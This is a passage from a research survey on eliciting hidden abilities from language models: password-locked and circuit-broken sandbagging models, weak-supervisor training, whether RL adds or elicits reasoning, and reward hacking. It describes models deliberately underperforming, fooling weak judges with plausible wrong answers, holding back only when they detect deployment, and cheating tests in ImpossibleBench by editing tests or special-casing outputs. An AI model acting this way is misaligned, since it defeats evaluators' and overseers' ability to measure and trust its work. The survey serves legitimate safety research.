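Other evidence also suggested that the fine-tuned locks were fragile. On two of the four main tasks, a locked model improved slightly after training on a few of the weak model's answers. It had already learned to give these poor answers, so the improvement can't have come from imitating them. Presumably the extra training disturbed the lock. The team found that this effect was much too small to explain the success of good demonstrations.

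Researchers have since found something like a switch inside locked models. When Le and colleagues gradually moved a small model's activations from their locked value towards their honest value, accuracy stayed low until they were about 60% of the way there, then rose sharply. A related study, *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026), describes how such a switch may work. Early layers of the network produce a signal to hold back, and a later layer uses it to settle the answer. If researchers correct the signal at a single layer between them, the model usually answers as well as it can.

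A lock of this kind may be easy for training to turn off, which would help explain why one demonstration can be enough. Whether natural sandbagging would work the same way is less clear. Even planted locks work differently depending on how people made them. Le and colleagues prompted some models to answer badly and trained others to do so. The direction that unlocked the prompted models recovered almost nothing in the trained ones.

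Greenblatt and colleagues list several similar limits to their own work. A password lock follows a simple rule, but a real model might hide an ability for other reasons and in ways that depend on the context. Real models might also explore less than the locked ones, whose visible behaviour imitated good answers. The hidden ability may also have been unusually prominent, because the team had trained the models to do the task well when given the password. A real model's hidden ability might be further from its normal behaviour.

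A model may underperform by accident because it has never had a reason to use an ability, and a few demonstrations may not be enough to bring that ability out. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore consider their results less informative about accidental failures than about deliberate sandbagging. They also didn't study developers who hide a model's abilities from auditors and make the model resistant to fine-tuning.

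In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared ways of bringing out abilities from ordinary password-locked models and from a new type, called circuit-broken models, that is meant to be harder to unlock. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* explains that further training makes a circuit-broken model's internal representations change, and not just its answers, when the password is absent.

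Le and colleagues report that in experiments by Hofstätter and colleagues, prompting and fine-tuning could both bring out hidden abilities, but activation steering, which adds a fixed adjustment to the model's activations as it runs, failed. Only fine-tuning worked for writing code, the hardest case, so Hofstätter and colleagues recommended it.

Prompting worked in *The Elicitation Game* but was unreliable against Cedar, so its success depends on the lock. Steering may have failed for Hofstätter and colleagues because of how they did it. On two of the password-locked models that team had released, Le and colleagues recovered 94% and 99% of the missing performance by setting the activations to their honest value instead of adding to them. This isn't black-box training, and it requires some examples of the model behaving honestly, which evaluators may not have.

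Training models not to refuse requests has also had mixed results. It brought out hidden abilities in *The Elicitation Game*, but Taylor and colleagues got no improvement from it on either Cedar or Oak. They note that earlier studies often used training examples much closer to the test. Their models also gave plausible wrong answers instead of refusing, and learning to be more compliant doesn't necessarily correct those answers.

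Fine-tuning has not always worked on circuit-broken models either. When Le and colleagues built their own, fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the missing performance. The model still did almost as well as the original when given the password, so the ability was there. The result is surprising because the task was multiple-choice science questions, for which people can easily demonstrate correct answers. One fine-tuning method on a small model isn't a serious effort in Carlsmith's sense, but if a serious effort also failed, the model would be an exception even to his weaker hypothesis. Hofstätter and colleagues had more success fine-tuning their own models, and differences in the locks or the training settings could explain why.

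How much ability a circuit-broken model seems to recover also depends on how researchers measure it. On one such model, released by Hofstätter and colleagues, the activation method seemed to recover 89% of the missing performance when judged by which answer letter the model preferred. But when the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent. Recovery was 35% when counting only coherent answers, which better reflects the ability most people would care about.

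### A stronger model with weaker supervisors

The experiments so far mostly rely on someone who can provide correct answers or check them reliably. Ryd and colleagues (2026) asked what happens when the people or models doing the training are less able than the model being trained. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally* describes their study as a contest between two teams.

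A red team trained gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, to underperform when a system prompt (instructions that come before the user's request) told it to. The model then gave plausible but deliberately wrong answers up to 90% of the time on Olympiad mathematics, difficult science questions and competitive programming.

A blue team tried to restore the model's performance. It had ten examples with verified answers and two much weaker supervisor models, GPT-4o-mini and the still weaker Llama 3.1-8B, that could write demonstrations and judge answers. The red team knew exactly how the blue team would train the model and could prepare for it, which was meant to make the results conservative.

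The table shows how much of the model's full performance each approach recovered, according to The Decoder.

| Training | Source of demonstrations or reward | Performance recovered |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | GPT-4o-mini | 85–94% |
| SFT | Llama 3.1-8B | 40% on mathematics |
| SFT | Ten verified examples | 83–99% |
| RL | Weak supervisors | Almost nothing in nearly all runs on mathematics |
| RL | Ten verified examples | Failed |
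| SFT, then RL | Weak supervisors, including Llama 3.1-8B | 88–99% |

RL alone failed for different reasons depending on the source of the reward. When a weak supervisor judged the answers, the model learned to write wrong answers that sounded convincing, which raised its reward without improving its accuracy. By Carlsmith's definition, these tasks weren't really checkable for that supervisor, because it couldn't determine whether an answer was right. The failure therefore doesn't count against his main hypothesis, but it shows how much the hypothesis depends on a good checker.

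With the ten verified examples, the checker was reliable, but the model kept giving wrong answers, so RL had no correct ones to reinforce. This is closer to the kind of failure Carlsmith worried about, but it is not a strong counterexample, because ten problems are very few for RL and SFT on the same examples worked well. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Exploration Hacking* that models fine-tuned to resist RL elicitation did so in some domains, although SFT quickly restored the ability.

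SFT on weak demonstrations, by contrast, doesn't need the model to find a correct answer by itself, because the demonstrations show it a different way to behave. But the model also learns to copy the supervisor's mistakes. With Llama 3.1-8B on Olympiad mathematics, where the problems were often too hard for the supervisor, SFT recovered only 40%.

Running SFT before RL largely avoided both problems. Even poor demonstrations made the model hold back less consistently. It began making real attempts, some better than anything the supervisor could have written, and RL could then reward those. With Llama 3.1-8B as the supervisor, this recovered 88% of the model's performance on mathematics and 99% on science.

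RL with the same weak judge had earlier taught the model to deceive the judge. It worked after the SFT stage partly because the model was now making real attempts that RL could reward, and even a mediocre checker can help once there are successes to find. Ryd and colleagues also tested a model that had already learned to fool the supervisor, and SFT weakened that skill enough for RL to bring out the real ability.

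Greenblatt and colleagues had seen a similar pattern on models less than a tenth of the size, when a few mediocre demonstrations made RL faster and more successful. The two experiments used different tasks, locks and kinds of reward, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that combining demonstrations with RL works on planted locks. It also makes the main hypothesis more plausible for some tasks people can't do, because they or an AI assistant may only need to demonstrate a reasonable attempt rather than a correct solution. The need for a reasonable attempt still excludes tasks like revealing Shlegeris's secret slogan.

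### When the model can tell training from use

Combining SFT and RL works only if the model can't tell whether it is in training or in ordinary use. If it can, it may answer correctly during training and hold back afterwards. Training is then unlikely to change the model's behaviour in ordinary use, because its behaviour during training is already good.

Ryd and colleagues tested this by giving the locked model clues about whether it was in training or in use. With Llama 3.1-8B as the supervisor, recovery fell from 88% to 36% on mathematics and from 99% to 60% on science. In some runs, SFT reduced the sandbagging at first, but RL brought part of it back. The model had learned to answer correctly in training while keeping its ability to hold back in use.

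To prevent this, developers would have to make the two situations look the same to the model, with matching system prompts, request formats and other context. This could be difficult because real users send long, messy requests with files and earlier messages attached, while training tasks often have a recognisable style and a clear right answer. The Decoder notes that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 had found models getting better at recognising tests and changing their behaviour accordingly.

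However, a model that uses this strategy reveals its ability during training to anyone who can check its answers. That may be enough for an evaluator. The strategy does more harm to people who want the model to keep working well after training, and to evaluators whose supervisors are too weak to recognise a correct answer.

The sandbagging in this study may also have been shallower than sandbagging that develops during a model's original training. Taylor and colleagues give a similar warning about their own results. A model that reasons about its situation might adapt to attempts to bring out its abilities, whereas a password-locked model just follows the rule it learned.

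Ryd and colleagues used short tasks with one answer each. In a long programming or research project, a model could hold back at many points, for example by reading the wrong data file or introducing a subtle logical error that affects the result much later. A weak supervisor would then have to judge a large amount of work in which most steps are sound, and the training would have to make the model try its best at every step.

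## Whether reinforcement learning on ordinary models brings out ability or adds it

Companies that train models to reason often start from a base model, which has learned to continue text but has had no fine-tuning, and then use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic checker gives the reward. Scores in mathematics and programming often rise a great deal. The training may have brought out an ability that the base model rarely showed, or it may have built a new one. Nobody has locked these models, so there is no password that would reveal what they could already do.

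The usual starting point for this dispute is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes its "zero" setting as reinforcement learning (RL) applied directly to a base model, without supervised fine-tuning first. Many researchers believed that models trained this way discover new methods of reasoning, such as listing cases or reflecting on their own work, much as earlier RL programs had discovered strategies in Go. Yue and colleagues tested this by giving base models many more attempts at each problem.

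### Counting attempts

Their measure was pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model solves a problem in 2% of attempts. In 128 attempts it finds at least one solution with probability 1 − 0.98¹²⁸, or about 92%. If RL then raises the success rate to 60%, single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) is 30 times higher, but the base model could already solve the problem, so the training may only have changed what the model tends to do. If the base model's success rate had been zero, more attempts would not have helped, and the training must have added something.

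Researchers can't observe *p* directly, so they usually sample *n* answers, where *n* is at least *k*, count the *c* correct ones, and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers out of *n*. If one of four answers is correct, three of the six possible pairs include it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%.

### Base models that catch up

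Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The models came from the Qwen and Llama families and had 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each pair got the same prompts, with no worked examples. The trained models did better when *k* was small, but the original models caught up as *k* reached the tens or hundreds, and usually overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at *k* = 128.

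They also tracked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model during GRPO training on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others. The table gives the percentage of these test problems it solved.

| Stage of training | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
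| 150 steps | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) on the training problems more than quadrupled, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell slightly. On new problems, the last 300 training steps raised pass@1 by about three points and lowered pass@256 by more than four. An evaluator who uses RL to bring out an ability and then tests only the trained model could therefore miss problems that the original model sometimes solved.

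The base model doesn't always score higher, though. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems from the MATH collection, all six RL algorithms in the study gave a pass@256 slightly above the base model's 96.2%. Scores that close to 100% leave little room for a difference. The evidence here is stronger for the claim that RLVR makes few new problems solvable than for the claim that it always makes some unsolvable.

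Losses on some problems can also offset gains on others in an average, so it helps to look at which problems each model solved. Of 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition, the base model solved 23 with enough attempts. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model never solved.

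Yue and colleagues contrast this with distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model stayed well above its base model even at large *k*. They conclude that distillation can add new reasoning patterns, while current RLVR makes existing ones more likely.

Their explanation is that there are so many possible texts that RL would almost never find a correct answer without guidance from pre-training. But that guidance also keeps most attempts close to what the model would have written anyway, and the unusual attempts are mostly nonsense and go unrewarded.

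Further evidence comes from a test of how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions. They were quite likely, but the test covered only two AIME problems and averaged over all the tokens, the small pieces of text that a model writes. A solution could therefore score well even if it depended on a few choices that the base model would seldom make.

### Changing only the sampling

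If RLVR mostly makes good answers more likely, a better way of sampling from the base model might do the same without training. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by raising the base model's probability for each complete answer to a power, usually the fourth, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. This makes answers that were already likely much more likely.

Suppose a model can begin a solution in two ways. Beginning A leads to one complete answer, with an overall probability of 40%, and beginning B leads to two, with 30% each. The usual way to make sampling less random adjusts the probabilities one token at a time. Raising the probabilities of the two beginnings to the fourth power would favour B, about 84% to 16%, because B starts with 60%. Raising the probabilities of the complete answers to the same power instead gives A's answer about 61% and each of B's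 about 19%. Karan and Du argue that adjusting the probabilities of complete answers helps with reasoning, where an opening that looks promising on average may not lead to any single convincing solution.

Nobody can list every possible answer, so the method works by revision. The model writes a block of text. The software picks a random earlier point, has the model rewrite everything after it, and compares how probable the two versions are under the base model. It then keeps one version, using a rule that favours the more probable. The software repeats this ten times before moving on to the next block, and never checks whether the answer is right.

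The table shows the percentage correct for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that had extra pre-training on mathematics. The GRPO version had trained on MATH problems.

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (hard science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Less random sampling | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Karan and Du's method | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

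On MATH-500, the new method recovered 87% of GRPO's gain, at the price of writing about nine times as much text. But simply making the sampling less random recovered 67%. A large part of what looks like an effect of training can therefore come from testing the base model with a poor sampling setting. (The method's biggest win, on HumanEval with a small Microsoft model called Phi-3.5-mini, is less impressive than it looks. There GRPO had pushed the score down from 21.3% to 13.4%.)

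Karan and Du's method does much worse on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested it on 120 AIME problems in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. RL raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 10.0% to 19.3%, while the method did no better than always taking the likeliest next token. On MATH-500, it recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from RL across three models. The figure is lower partly because their base model had fairly low randomness, so the baseline already included the easy improvement. On AIME, the method also ran into a length limit, and the share of attempts with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%.

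Zhang and colleagues then looked for where in a solution the gain from RL arises. They generated solutions with the base model but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain on AIME.

Some of the gain from RL came from the model's first word. The trained model almost always opened with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%, or 35% of the gain. One word can't teach competition mathematics, so this part of the ability must have been in the base model already. Later choices mattered more, and simple rules couldn't replace them. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but making the base model write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places cut its accuracy to 4.5%. RL seems to have taught the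 model when a check was worth making.

The trained model's lead again disappeared with more attempts. It led by 52% to 43% at *k* = 64, but by *k* = 256 both models solved about 61%. The mixture of the two models solved 67.5%, significantly more than the trained model alone, although its lead over the base model could be due to chance. So some of the trained model's choices are more useful than its own pass@256 suggests. Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove RL created solutions the base model could never produce.

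### Random rewards and weak teachers

Shao and colleagues got a more surprising result in 2025 when they rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random. A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so it can't teach mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of faulty rewards in RLVR, reports that accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse.

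*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found the same contrast between Qwen and Llama, including when it rewarded *wrong* answers. The suspected cause was that Qwen had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1-8B. On new problems that no model could have memorised, only correct rewards gave steady improvement.

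*Reasoning or Memorization?* found another fault in the comparison. The Qwen base models performed much worse with the official chat template, a standard layout for conversations. If researchers test a base model in that layout, its starting score is too low, and some of the later gain is just the model getting used to the format. Base models often make formatting errors, which is partly why *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new base model, uses pass@k with many samples for hard problems.

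Memorised answers may not fully explain the gains. Shao and colleagues proposed that limiting the size of training updates happens to favour whatever the model already tends to do, and Qwen tends to reason by writing code, which works well on these problems. A third group found this effect too small to matter and reported gains on other models. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also cites experiments in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm. The cause is still in dispute, and *Checking the Checkers* points out that the studies differ in their prompts, models and training settings.

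Whatever causes the gains, training with random rewards is a useful control. If a model improves as much with random rewards as with correct ones, the improvement can't have come from the information in the correct rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes using random-reward training to measure a model's dormant ability. It argues that the gains depend on what the starting model can already do with the information in the prompt. The method would need no answer key, but a model that failed to improve might still have the ability.

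Weak teachers provide better evidence that ordinary models have unused ability, because a teacher can't pass on skill it doesn't have. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained models on reasoning written by much weaker ones and recovered close to 94% of the gains from RL at a much lower cost. This resembles the earlier finding that poor demonstrations can restore a sandbagging model's performance, except that these students had not been made to underperform. They may have learned from their teachers to reason at length, while already having the ability to reason well. But a weak reasoner still knows some things that its student doesn't, so the students may also have learned a little new skill.

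### Problems the base model never solves

The case for new ability rests partly on ProRL, a 2025 project that ran RL for much longer than usual. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) summarises ProRL as claiming that prolonged RL can let a model solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. Yue and colleagues' results don't rule this out, since they left open whether much larger training runs would let the trained model overtake the base model. The trend in their one run of 450 steps was away from that outcome, but ProRL also controlled its training carefully to keep it going.

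It is easier to find a problem that only the trained model solves than to show that the difference is real. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compares 20 published RL models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to their starting models. Yang sampled eight answers to each problem and divided the gains into three parts: finishing more answers within the length limit, getting more of the finished answers right, and solving problems for which the starting model finished all eight answers and got every one wrong.

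When the token limit was low, 82% of the change came from finishing answers within it. On problems where RL models did better at a limit of about 4,000 tokens, they scored 68% and their starting models scored 44%. With about 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80%. When the limit was high enough, most of the gain came from being right more often. The third part of the change, which Yang calls reach, added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of his four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

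He then checked 121 cases in which only the RL model had solved a physics problem:

- In 87, the starting model solved the problem when it got 56 more attempts.
- In 22, the difference disappeared when he generated the answers again.
- In nine, the answers differed only in their form.
- Three held up as real differences in physics.

Two of another 23 cases also held up, for a total of five out of 144. ProRL v2, a later model in the ProRL line, was among the 20. Its gain on physics at its own training limit came from finishing more answers in time. That doesn't refute the original claim, which concerned other problems and much more sampling. Yang's starting models had also already learned long reasoning by distillation, so they had less to gain than a plain base model would.

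He also looked for the step that made an RL model's solution right. His readers could identify a decisive step in 26 cases where the starting model was sometimes right, and in all 26 that step appeared somewhere in the starting model's answers. In 17 of them, it also appeared in wrong answers, where the model stated the step but failed to carry it through.

### Old skills in new combinations

The chance of completing a long solution is the product of the chances of getting each step right, as in the earlier example of a 20-step hack. If a base model gets each of 20 steps right half the time, it completes all of them about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If RL on easier problems raises the chance for each step to 95%, the model solves the whole problem 36% of the time, even though it has learned no new steps.

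*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes a model better at small subtasks it can already solve, and that these skills then combine into solutions that were absent from the base model. Both sides of the debate could accept this explanation. One would call the result elicitation because the base model could already do each step, and the other would call it a new ability because the base model lacked the full solution.

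Several experiments test whether skills combine in this way. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) used an artificial task and, according to *Composition-RL* (2026), showed that training on combined problems can produce new reasoning skills. *Composition-RL* trained models on pairs of ordinary problems, joined so that solving the second required the answer to the first, and tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model was right 69% of the time after this training, compared with 40% after RL on single problems. The improvement was 27 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter model, 10 for a 14-billion-parameter model and 20 for a 30-billion-parameter model.

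These models had practised only on pairs, so what they learned carried over to longer chains. But the comparison models already solved 40% to 70% of the chains in a single attempt. The experiment therefore shows that RL can teach a model to combine skills more reliably, but not that it can teach a model to solve problems it never solved before.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studies Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, one answer is 7 × 3 + 5. Researchers can draw each answer as a tree, with smaller calculations as its branches. After RL, models could handle more numbers than they had trained on and tree shapes they hadn't seen. They learned shallow, balanced trees first and continued to struggle with deep, right-leaning ones. Park and colleagues argue that pass@k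 alone misses this kind of progress because it measures only whether a model found an answer, not how the model built it.

*OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics problems built to separate these effects, found that RL greatly improved individual skills, often to above 69% accuracy, but that the improvement didn't reliably carry over to problems that combined them. For example, RL brought no improvement on problems that needed both greatest common divisors and the roots of polynomials. When a problem needed a different strategy from the one the model had trained on, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. The model could combine skills only if they were closely related and it had trained on them enough together.

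These studies therefore disagree partly because their models trained on different kinds of problems. RL on pairs of problems rewards a model for connecting two skills, while RL on single problems never does. This suggests that someone trying to bring out a hidden ability should train the model to connect skills as well as to use each one.

### A little help at the edge

A small amount of teaching may help a model with problems it fails on every attempt. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They sampled 256 answers per problem to find where a model's successes became rare or stopped. They then chose ten problems it barely solved and ten it just failed to solve, had a stronger model write solutions, and fine-tuned the weaker model on them before running GRPO. They did this three times.

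Across five models, ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, consistent with Yue and colleagues' results. With the teacher's help, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the original models. The test problems differed from the 60 or so the teacher had solved, so the models can't have copied the answers.

It is harder to say whether the teacher added an ability. By the earlier standard of 1,000 demonstrations, the models could already solve these problems. But the teacher's solutions deliberately showed general habits, such as trying several approaches, and 60 examples may be enough to teach such habits. In either case, failing a problem 256 times didn't mean that a model was far from being able to solve it. Evaluators who relied on sampling alone would have underestimated what these models could do after about 60 demonstrations and some RL.

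In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models, with up to 12 billion parameters, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations followed by RL. A higher score after SFT was a poor predictor of the score after RL. In some cases, a model that SFT had improved did substantially worse after RL than a base model trained with RL alone.

Pass@k at large *k* predicted the outcome much better, as did how well the model predicted unseen examples of reasoning. One would expect this if RL mostly amplifies successes the model already produces occasionally. SFT on short or similar examples can raise the score on a single attempt but reduce the variety that RL needs. So a developer estimating how much RL could bring out of a model should look at its rare successes as well as its average score.

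### How the tests mislead, and what would settle the matter

Lucky guesses make base models look more able than they are. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program guessing at random would have a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts, and a 64% chance in 1,024. A model that really solved the problem once in a thousand attempts would have the same pass@k. Real models favor some answers over others, but base models give more varied answers than trained ones, which probably gives them more lucky hits at large *k*.

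Yue and colleagues checked for guessing by reading the base model's solutions. Among the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, the model had reached the right answer to 25, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. On AIME, they first removed problems that the model could sometimes answer without any reasoning. Of the six remaining hard problems they could judge, the model had a sound solution to five. Guessing therefore doesn't explain most of its successes, though these samples are small. Guessing is less of a concern in programming, since a random program has almost no chance of passing a good set of tests.

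A small *k* has the opposite effect, making RL appear to add more ability than it does. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 99% chance of failing eight attempts in a row. If researchers sample thousands of problems and pick out those that only the trained model solved, some will be there by chance. This could explain why so many of Yang's 121 cases disappeared.

Even a large *k* doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. If a model fails all *n* attempts, we can say with 95% confidence only that its true success rate is below about 3/*n*. After 1,024 failures, it could still succeed once in 350 attempts. Yue and colleagues' 450-step run sampled 1,024 answers per step across 2,000 problems, or about 230 attempts per problem over the whole run. If the base model had failed a problem 256 times, training would probably have produced few correct answers to it,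 if any. RL could make such a problem solvable mainly by improving the model on other problems, and a test needs to isolate this effect.

A decisive test would use new problems whose checker can't be passed by guessing, such as writing formal proofs or programs that must pass thorough tests. Researchers would hold some of these problems back from training. Before training, they would record the base model's success rate on each problem, using its best prompt, a sensible level of randomness and plenty of room to finish. After training, they would sample the base and trained models again on every held-back problem that seemed newly solvable, and compare the results with those of a copy of the base model trained on random rewards.

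When a base model solves a problem too rarely for sampling to measure, researchers could estimate its success rate by dividing a solution into stages. They would start the model from a correct partial solution at each stage, measure how often it completes that stage, and multiply the rates. A model that completes each of ten stages 20% of the time has about a one in ten million chance of completing all ten. If a trained model then solved the problem reliably, it would have learned to chain together steps the base model could already do. If the base model could never complete one of the stages, even from a correct start, and the trained model could, reinforcement learning would have added that step.

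Researchers can best tell whether RL brought out an ability or added it when they know what the model learned before RL began. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* generates all its pre-training text from a known set of rules, so software can check every step of a solution against them. Such a model is far simpler than one trained on much of the internet. With a real base model, researchers can check whether a step appears in its samples, as Yang did, but they can't be sure the model lacked a step just because they never saw it.

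## Passing the check without having the property

A model that can't do a task can still pass the check by guessing or by reward hacking. Reward hacking can spoil an attempt to bring out a hidden ability, because the score goes up and people conclude that the training worked even though the ability is still hidden.

### How training changes an error rate

Training favours whatever a checker accepts, so a checker that is accurate on a model's ordinary outputs can fail on the ones the model writes after training. If the bad outputs that pass have something in common, training can raise their share of the model's outputs from one in 1,000 to nearly all.

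Suppose a model can hack a computer but does so in only one attempt in 100,000. A program checks each attempt by looking for the blue banana in a picture of the screen. It never misses a real banana, but it wrongly accepts one bad attempt in 1,000, always because it mistakes a certain blue error message for the banana. The model can trigger that message without hacking anything. In a million attempts there will be about ten real hacks and 1,000 error messages, so about 99% of the rewards go to attempts that only triggered the error message.

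To see what happens next, we can extend the earlier small model to three outcomes: a real hack, the error message and an ordinary failure. Each has its own parameter, and each training step changes that parameter by

(probability of the outcome) × (its reward − the average reward).

Real hacks and the error message earn the same reward, but the error message starts out 100 times as likely, so its parameter rises 100 times as fast. By the time the error message makes up half of all attempts, real hacks have risen to about one in 6,200, mostly because ordinary failures have become less common. When the error message makes up 99% of attempts, real hacks have fallen to about one in 31,000, and they become even rarer if training continues.

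*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses this process for a fixed checker that never rejects correct work. It shows that false successes influence training in proportion to their share of all accepted outputs, other things being equal. Real success falls while the reward rises when the checker accepts more outputs, but the loss from a larger share of them being false is greater than the gain from accepting more.

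Random errors at the same rate would mostly slow the training down. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simplified version of GRPO, provided the checker is more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one. In the programming experiments of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the best average test score was 0.892 when both error rates were 5% and 0.869 when both were 30%, though each figure comes from a single run.

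Demonstrations can reverse the outcome in the illustration. Suppose people demonstrate attacks on similar computers, and real hacks then occur in one attempt in 100, while the error message still occurs in one in 1,000. Ten out of eleven passes are now real, and in the small model the error message fades away. In general, demonstrations help in this way if they make real success more common than the most common false success before training with the reward begins.

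The demonstrations also have to be free of reward hacking. *Checking the Checkers* reports an experiment in which six models first learned from worked solutions, 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of RL, and their real performance collapsed. Of eight models that skipped the worked solutions, two also learned to hack, but their real performance only levelled off. The experiment involved few models, but it suggests that even slight contamination may do harm.

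### Planted faults and natural ones

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted faults in an otherwise perfect checker and used it to train models to do sums with long decimals. In one version, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the perfect checker. The model replaced its usual working with some Python code, made up the output and gave that as its answer. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it in front of mostly sensible working, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

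The checker's initial error rate did not reliably predict the damage to the models. In another version, the checker accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the right one. Egashira and colleagues then halved this range, so that wrong answers passed only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. Fewer wrong answers passed at the start, but the models ended up worse, apparently because training now pushed them in one direction.

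Some faults did no harm. A trigger that was rare at first and tended to appear in worse answers usually became rarer, because correct answers without it earned more reward. But these models got about 20% of the sums right before training. A model that is hiding an ability may give almost no correct answers, so there may be too few to outweigh a rare trigger. I therefore expect the same fault to be more dangerous in elicitation than in ordinary training.

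Checkers that people use have faults like these. According to *Checking the Checkers*, some language models used as judges approve an answer consisting of a single colon. In one training run with a faulty judge, 94% of the outputs became the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the model had learned to submit nothing.

A checker can also measure the wrong property accurately. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) gave models examples of trains, some going east and some west, and asked for the rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The checker tested only whether the answer sorted the given trains correctly. Models trained with verifiable rewards, including GPT-5, often listed each train's direction instead of giving a rule. GPT-4o and other models without that training didn't do this. The two groups differ in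 many other ways, so the comparison can't prove that the training was the cause. But in a separate training run, the checker's score and the true score began to diverge after about 250 steps.

The best evidence on the other side comes from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), a study of how ordinary weak tests affect training. Zhang trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model twice on 250 short programming tasks, once with the original tests (about three per task) and once with about 105 extra tests per task instead. He published his main predictions before collecting the data.

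The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the model trained with them was only 0.2 points worse on new tasks, and a gap of more than 0.75 points was unlikely given the data. False successes were about as common in the first training steps as at the end. About half of those Zhang examined were programs that were actually wrong, and the rest were due to faults in the extra tests or were otherwise disputable. The untrained model already made the same errors.

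This fits the illustration quite well. In the largest group of false successes that Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were different, so there was no shared trick for the reward to strengthen. Real success was also common from the start. Zhang limits his claims to small models and 400 steps, and a more capable model might find tricks that these couldn't.

### Tests that no correct program can pass

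When a model passes a test, it is often hard to tell whether it cheated. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by changing the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written descriptions. For example, if the task is to write a function that recognises prime numbers, a changed test might require the function to classify 7 as not prime. The researchers told the model to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that was wrong, so it could pass only by cheating.

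GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks based on SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to real software projects, when one expected test result was altered. It passed 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained programming problems with one altered result, it passed only 2.9%.

Some models edited the tests. Others wrote objects that compared as equal to anything, or functions that counted their calls and returned a different answer on the second. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

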